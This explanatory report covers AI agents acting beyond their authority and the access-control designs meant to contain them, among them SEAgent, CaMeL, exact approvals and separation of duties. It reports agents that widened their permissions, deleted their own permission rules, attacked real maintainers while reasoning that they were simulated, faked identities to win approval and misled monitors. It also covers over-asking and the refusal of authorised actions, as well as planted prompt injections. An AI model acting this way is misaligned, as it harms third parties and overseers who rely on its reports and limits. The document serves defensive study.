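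### Wider permissions in everyday work

In ordinary use, an agent can avoid future approval gates by obtaining more permission than it needs. This would have happened in the billing case at Anthropic if the automated reviewer had not blocked the administrator role the agent chose. The user had asked for read-only access, so ambiguity in the instruction is unlikely to explain the choice. The agent may have picked that role because it was certain to include access to the bills.

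One developer has reported that Claude Code removed its own permission rules. A single report can't establish how often this happens, but it points to a weakness in any setup where the agent can edit the file that contains its rules, because the agent can then remove an approval requirement without anyone's approval. Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no part of a policy may come from a model's output would rule this out.

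Nobody knows how common these cases are, and nobody can find out by counting complaints on Reddit. Anthropic searched a much larger set of records, about 481 million transcripts, for incidents like its own four break-ins and found no others of similar severity. But these transcripts came from training, evaluations and other internal work, and the search looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found an agent that quietly widened its permissions on a customer's computer.

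### Replaying the attack with different information

Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test has several plausible explanations. It may have believed that the maintainer was part of a simulation, or not understood that its instructions excluded the maintainer. The difficulty of the task may have pushed it towards extreme measures. Or it may have recognised the boundary and disregarded it. These explanations predict different behaviour when the agent's information changes, and AISI tested this by replaying the run.

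UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced the follow-up in October, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The replay used compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. The agent continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another program generated fake results for its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet.

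Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers asked it separately about the situation, it usually answered, after about four statements, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. It could therefore reach the right conclusion when asked, but did not act on it. Pochampally found a milder gap between judgment and action, in which models judged that they should ask the user but did not ask in a similar task.

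The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the agent not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly had far more effect than the information about the maintainer.

The table sets these results beside others that help to separate the explanations.

| Model and source | What the agent knew or was told | Result |
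|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, AISI replay | 16 statements indicating that the target was real and uninvolved | Attacked in all 25 runs |
| Mythos 5, AISI replay | The same statements and an explicit prohibition | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |
| Mythos 5, original AISI test | The route needed for the intended solution was forbidden | Tried that route in 7 of 10 runs |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic replay | Unambiguous evidence of the real internet | Stopped |
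| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic replay | Signs that nobody had authorised the attack | Attacked much less often |

Anthropic's results come from replaying its own incidents with misconfigured internet access. Mythos 5 also continued there when the evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. The 16 statements in AISI's replay did not stop it. The two replays used different incidents and different edits, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

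### Was the belief in a simulation genuine?

Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, and Anthropic at first took such statements at face value. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements about them.

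Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real and sorted its bad arguments into types. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. That argument assumes that attacking the project was the intended solution.

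Every bad argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive is to complete the task. They suggest training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them continue, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

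Anthropic found something similar when it showed individual tool results from its own incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5. Without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

Reasoning of this kind can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of its incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Auto mode's reviewer, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably.

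A false belief also cannot explain cases where agents knew that their target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was in scope because it had the same name as the fictional target. Its behaviour improved when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised, so it seems to have misunderstood its authority and never checked. One of OpenAI's agents seems more likely to have disregarded the limits of its authority. It described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope, but then referred to its goal of finding a solution.

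### Hard tasks and missing boundaries

OpenAI's figures support the idea that hard tasks push agents towards forbidden routes. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents that drove the incident also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

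Difficulty may explain why an agent looks for another route, but it doesn't determine which routes it's willing to take. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
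|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Agents also tried to win approval in these exercises, which were entirely simulated, including the human reviewers. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs and influenced a reviewer in 11. The behaviour in the original incident was therefore not limited to one model or one run.

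When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. The other five models' reasoning was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored 0% mainly because it could not find a way to carry out an attack, rather than out of restraint, and it might complete more attacks where they are easier.

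The clearest practical lesson is that stating a boundary can reduce overstepping but may not prevent it. The prohibition in AISI's replay cut attacks from every run to about one in eight. Qu and colleagues similarly found that Claude Code stopped overstepping when the prompt stated what the user had consented to. But in the misconfigured tasks, where obeying the instructions meant failing to find the intended solution, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in most runs. The wording and setting also differed, and both samples are small, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, developers who forbid the only workable route can't rely on the instruction alone, and may do better to give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

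### Are newer models better behaved?

The newer Claude models in AISI's exercises attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. As in the sandbox tests, a model that identifies a situation as a possible test may behave better than usual.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some separate evidence for its view, since adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training did not include. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the problem in Mythos 5.

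The size of the improvement also depends on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's exercises, those two newer models attempted an attack in at most 1% of runs. The models in Anthropic's simulation acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear whether they would have done the same to real people.

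UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have acted differently than it would on the real internet. Its attacks were still outside the scope of its instructions.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise researchers against disregarding misbehaviour that follows a model's statement about being in a simulation. Mythos 5 made such statements while contacting real people, and OpenAI has found signs of models believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

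## Which designs keep an agent within its authority?

A business that gives an agent a payment key can't rely on the model alone, because even a well-behaved model sometimes misreads its instructions. Software around the model can enforce limits even when that happens. It can narrow the agent's rights to what the user and the task need, restrict what outside text can influence, tie each approval to one action, and prevent the agent from approving its own requests.

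### The overlap of user, agent and task

The salary request described earlier succeeded because the HR database checked only the agent's rights. With intersected rights, an agent can do only what its user may do, what the agent itself may do and what the task calls for:

*R* = *R_user* ∩ *R_agent* ∩ *S_task*

Each term is a set of actions. Reading everyone's salary is in *R_agent* and in *S_task*, because the agent can't answer the request without it. But the employee has no access to the database, so the action is not in *R_user* and therefore not in *R*. In Emily's case, she and her agent are both allowed to delete her mail, but she asked only for suggestions, so deletion is not in *S_task*.

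Business software already limits an application acting for a signed-in user to what both are permitted to do. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls this the "least privileged intersection" of the application's permissions and the user's privileges. In an example from Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an application has permission to update every profile in an organisation, but an ordinary employee who runs it still can't change a colleague's profile.

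The same calculation works along a chain of agents. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user delegates to a summarising agent, which delegates to another agent. The token records the whole path, and a policy engine allows only what every party on that path may do, so a handover can remove rights but never add them. This rule would have kept the smart home's front door shut, even when the owner's plumber needed to come in.

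The task's scope, *S_task*, is the hardest term to determine because it has to come from the request, while companies keep tables of what users and agents may do. *AgentCap* (2026) has developers list the purposes each tool may serve and checks every call against a fixed policy, which someone must write for each application. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) instead trained a small language model to predict which permissions a task needs.

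Noyan used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company and kept 100 for testing. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. The agent received a permission only if its department's limits allowed it, a classifier predicted that the task needed it, and no company rule forbade the combination. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and compared the total with that of an agent that held all 15. The department limits alone reduced the weighted total by 27.9%, and adding the classifier increased the reduction to 84.4%. The combination rules added no measurable benefit.

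These percentages count every permission removed, even those the task needed. In 21% of tasks, the agent lost at least one needed permission and would have had to stop or ask for more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, this happened in 11% of tasks, but the agent received an unneeded permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the smaller model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, which neither classifier achieved at any setting. The classifier also relies on the task description, so an outsider who can influence the description may be able to widen the agent's permissions.

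A task may also have several adequate scopes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can prepare a report on the user's own computer or send the records to an outside analysis service. Each permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, yet the task doesn't require any of the extra disclosure. If *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* needs and *G* is the set the principal has granted, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

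*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*.

It should ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

Intersections check one action at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of several permitted actions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two others. If each may buy one item, the user can end up with two. *Bounded Agents* notes that standard delegation tokens don't limit combinations of actions or account for what an agent has already done. Preventing the second purchase requires a shared record that reserves the item for one agent before either buys it.

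A credential can also grant more than the policy allows. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential gives the agent a general permission to send mail. Because the credential doesn't restrict the recipient, the mail service would also accept a message to Bob.

### Labels and flow graphs in SEAgent

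Intersecting rights doesn't distinguish an owner's request from text in a customer's email, since both can reach the payment tool under the owner's rights. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose keeping separate records of who delegated authority and where content came from, and having the software check both at each tool call.

Ji and colleagues, whose smart-home demonstrations appeared earlier, built SEAgent, a system that tracks the movement of information. It labels tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is personal or unverified. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the paths in this graph against its policies.

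Each SEAgent policy has a goal (allow, deny or ask the user), a path to look for and a rule about the labels on that path. For example, one policy denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity. The search agent in the smart home is unverified and unlocking a door is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the unlock call even though a trusted lock agent makes it.

| Measure | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
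|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark | 39.14% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, conversations rewritten as one request, two tools | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, original conversations, average | 72.97% | 68.29% |
| Correct tool calls, original conversations, two tools | 74.39% | 50.00% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark. On ordinary tasks, results improved when there were three or more tools but dropped sharply when there were two. The drop occurred when its memory module was on. This module selects which earlier messages and results an agent sees, so the policies may not have caused the drop.

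Ji and colleagues measured security and task performance on different benchmarks. They tested the defence against confused deputies only in a case study, and left the policies out when they measured performance with several agents. The 0% result depends on accurate labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advised denying access unless a rule grants it.

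Labels for whole tools can be too coarse. Another SEAgent policy denies sensitive writes that follow unverified outside content. If a shop labelled customer email as unverified and refunds as sensitive, its assistant could not refund customers after reading their complaints. The shop could change the policy from "deny" to "ask", but then a person would have to approve every such refund.

### Values and plans in CaMeL

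CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks individual values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with an agent that has to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and tell him the time of a meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
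2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's policies.

Text planted in the channel can make the second model return a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The policies determine whether the wrong address causes harm. Ji and colleagues showed this with an owner who asked a CaMeL agent to give her daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. Planted text changed the ID, so the agent gave access to a stranger. A policy could reject any ID taken from a message, but that would also block the owner's request, since she had asked the agent to find the ID there. A narrower policy might accept the ID only from the daughter's own account.

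The CaMeL defense stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it in systems where a main agent delegates to others, giving each of five models 949 tasks containing an attack. They measured its drawbacks on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks.

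| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Loss of task success, all five models | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Loss of task success, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | about 14.3 points |

When each agent used CaMeL, all the attacks that still succeeded did so because the main agent put text from a tool into its instruction to another agent, whose planner then treated that text as a request from its user. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and using its interpreter to keep tool output out of the instructions.

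Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the easiest to mislead. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded. They also configured no policies on values, so the test measures only how well CaMeL protects the plan. Such policies would probably stop more attacks, but they could also block more work.

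CaMeL reduces task success enough to matter to anyone considering it. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data, so it could not add a step that later proved necessary. Stronger models lost less, perhaps because they anticipate more of what they will need.

Two later systems develop the plan further. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner an example of the violation to help it repair the program. The check is deliberately cautious, so it can reject some safe programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a computer screen. The planner writes branches in advance for what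 might appear on the screen.

### An approval for one exact action

An approval gate protects the user only if the action that runs is the one the user approved. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that an early version of his own system did not ensure this. It recorded a digest, a short fingerprint computed from content, of what the agent said it intended to do, but not of the file that would run. An agent could therefore obtain approval and then replace the file.

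The repaired version computes the digest of the exact file when the policy gate approves it and again just before it runs. Each approval also works only once. If *c* is the approved action, *c′* is the action about to run and *h* computes the digest, a system with expiring approvals would run *c′* only if

*h*(*c′*) = *h*(*c*), the approval has not expired, and nobody has used it before.

Changing the amount, recipient or file changes the digest, so the agent needs a new approval. The approval prompt must show the same values that go into the digest. If nobody answers within a fixed time, Jing's system treats the request as refused.

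Jing tested 31 ways of tampering with an approval or an approved action. Checking the file before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In a separate test that actually ran the actions, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy before this check was added, and none did afterwards. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reused approvals blocked from 77.8% to 100%. The tests found all four defects that Jing reports, while design reviews had found none, so developers should try to break this kind of control before relying on it.

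The full system also denied 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%) because the policy and the sandbox allowed different folders. Exact approvals did not cause these denials. Their main drawback is that they take up the approver's time, since an approval for one command does not cover the next. One remedy is to group actions. For example, a clerk could approve a list of twelve refunds with their amounts, and the digest could cover the whole list. Zhou and Zhang also suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, but the software would have to check those conditions each time.

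Timeouts are harder to handle because the agent can't tell whether a payment went through if the payment service doesn't reply. Payment services can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat the request exactly. It might split the payment in two or switch to another tool, and the service would treat this as a new request. The system should therefore treat the approval as used until it can confirm whether the original payment went through. Withdrawing the approval would prevent another attempt, but would not cancel a request that the service had already received.

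### Keeping the agent away from its own approval

Even an exact approval doesn't limit an agent that can grant it to itself. Sources of the idea that no single party should control a sensitive action include accounting and Saltzer and Schroeder's deposit box with two keys. David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties a central part of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They described how businesses have different people order goods, record their arrival and authorise payment, so that one dishonest employee can't invent a purchase and collect the money. They argued that software should enforce such divisions.

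Code review applies the same rule. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it. A project can also require approval from the people responsible for the affected code, and it can cancel earlier approvals when someone adds new changes, so that each approval applies only to a particular version.

Separation of duties requires that an agent's identity be unable to approve its own requests, create or control approvers, or edit the approval rules. Banning self-approval alone isn't enough, because an agent can invent other people to support its request, as one did for a malicious pull request in AISI's test. Microsoft's identity system blocks agent identities from permissions such as full control of all user accounts, even if an administrator is willing to grant them.

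Jing's system divides the work into four roles. A planner proposes actions, a policy gate decides on them, an executor runs the approved ones and an auditor reads the log. The agent can't write to the gate, the policy file or the log. In tests that treated the agent itself as the attacker, 98.3% of disguised dangerous actions succeeded without these controls and 7.7% with them. Removing the operating system's sandbox raised the figure to 30.8%, so separating roles helps much less if the agent can get around them.

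Instructions to the model were not a reliable alternative. Jing told three models to require approval before dangerous actions and asked each about the same cases five times. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

The auditor also needs a complete log. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 31.32% of the records disappeared without warning. A file lock fixed this but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

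Separate identities don't guarantee independent judgement. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can get around the separation by approving one another's requests, but he did not test for this. If a developer tells an agent to write code and then approves its pull request, the project has two identities on record but only one person has judged the change. Review by a second person takes time, and a company with a single employee has no one else to do it.

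### One refund through all four

A shop clerk asks an agent to refund a returned kettle. The customer paid $60, and the clerk may refund up to $100. The agent's payment key permits refunds of any size, and the agent has read the customer's email. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $50.

| What goes wrong | What stops it | Why the other designs may not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses the kettle with a $300 order and proposes that amount | Intersected rights, because the clerk's limit is $100 | The amount comes from the shop's own records, and a hurried approver may accept it |
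| Text in the customer's email leads the agent to propose $90 | Data tracking, because refund amounts must come from order records | The clerk may refund $90, and the approver may not know the price |
| The payment service doesn't reply, so the agent sends the approved $60 again | A single-use approval | The amount, its source and the approver are all correct |
| The agent raises the approval threshold to $100 to avoid waiting for the manager | Separation of duties, because the agent can't edit the rules | The refund itself is within the clerk's rights, and no approval is left to check |

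A ceiling like ScopeGate's would also stop the $300 refund, but not the $90 one. A credential broker would keep the payment key out of the agent's context, but it would not prevent any of the four mistakes.

Even with all four designs in place, the shop can pay a refund it doesn't owe. If someone at the warehouse records the wrong kettle as returned, the clerk has the right to refund it, the amount comes from the order records, and the manager approves exactly the refund that the shop pays.

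### Overstepping without an attacker

In AuthorizationBench, agents escalated their privileges under ordinary pressure, which conflicts with SEAgent's assumption that they do so only when attacked. Twelve of the 14 kinds of pressure that Zhang and colleagues identified involve no malice.

The assumption affects which actions SEAgent stops. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent also posts some of the user's sensitive code there. SEAgent might block the post because the agent had already read unverified outside content, but it would then also block the post if the user had asked for it. By contrast, when Gemini 3.8 Flash read a private finance file outside its workspace, it wrote nothing. If the agent is trusted and no unverified content is on the path, none of SEAgent's four basic policies would apply, so SEAgent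 would allow the file to be read.

CaMeL has a related weakness because a language model writes the plan. If the planner misreads Emily's request for suggestions as a request to delete mail, the deletion becomes part of the trusted program that the interpreter protects from outsiders. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw failures with no attacker, in which an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones. The main program had no step to detect the substitution, so it could continue with the wrong data.

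Intersected rights, exact approvals and separation of duties apply regardless of why the agent proposed an action. A clerk's $100 limit blocks a $300 refund whether the cause is a planted instruction or a misread order. These designs are therefore a better basis than data tracking for controlling ordinary overstepping, though data tracking is a useful addition for agents that read text from strangers. AuthorizationBench enforced no such limits, so its results can't show how much each design would help. Zhou and Zhang recommend that future tests measure both what an agent does and what unauthorised actions it could still take, since an agent that behaves well in a test may still have dangerous permissions.

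### Vague instructions

Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to "sort out the complaint about the kettle". The owner might want a refund, a replacement or an apology. Any technical rule has to compare the agent's action with a set of permitted actions, but the instruction doesn't specify which actions are permitted. The rule could therefore be too narrow and block a refund the owner wanted, or too broad and allow one the owner would have refused. A better model might predict the owner's wishes more accurately, but the owner may not have decided what to do about the complaint yet.

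*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* points out that the same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or a security breach, depending on who asked for it and why. A complete check would therefore have to determine which text led to an action and whether the action serves the user's objective. The paper defines functions for both, but presents them as theoretical requirements, and perfect versions may not exist in practice.

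Other information can sometimes settle the matter. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this from increasing the agent's authority. A trusted company directory can show which Alice the user meant, but a document that asks the agent to copy in Bob can't make Bob an authorised recipient. Similarly, the agent can apply a returns policy that offers refunds within 30 days if the owner has adopted it, but it can't rely on a customer's statement that the shop always pays refunds. Even a good policy won't cover every complaint, so the agent has to ask about the rest.

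### What asking costs

Models often ask for approval at the wrong times. When Jing told models to seek approval before dangerous actions, Claude Opus 5 also asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its answers about harmless tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 62.7%. Pochampally cites a finding that models often refuse authorised actions that merely look risky.

A question is worth asking if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Let *p* be the probability that the principal would object to the action, *q* the probability that the person answering notices the problem, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead wrongly and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

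*pqL* > *c*.

For example, suppose 5% of proposed refunds are wrong and each wrong refund costs the shop $40. Having a clerk who earns $20 an hour study a request for 33 seconds costs about 18 cents. If the clerk always notices a wrong refund, each review saves $2 on average. If the clerk notices only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, the saving falls to about 27 cents, which is only slightly more than the review costs. Asking would not be worthwhile before archiving a promotional email, where a mistake does almost no harm.

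This calculation leaves out delay. An agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer, and because silence counts as refusal, the task may fail. Frequent questions can also make people less attentive, which lowers *q* for the questions that matter.

Better timing can reduce the number of questions an agent asks. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the agent to explore within narrow limits before it asks for anything more. In the kettle case, the agent could read the order and the returns policy, then ask the owner whether to refund $60 or send a replacement. The owner would answer one specific question, and choosing the refund could also approve that exact payment.
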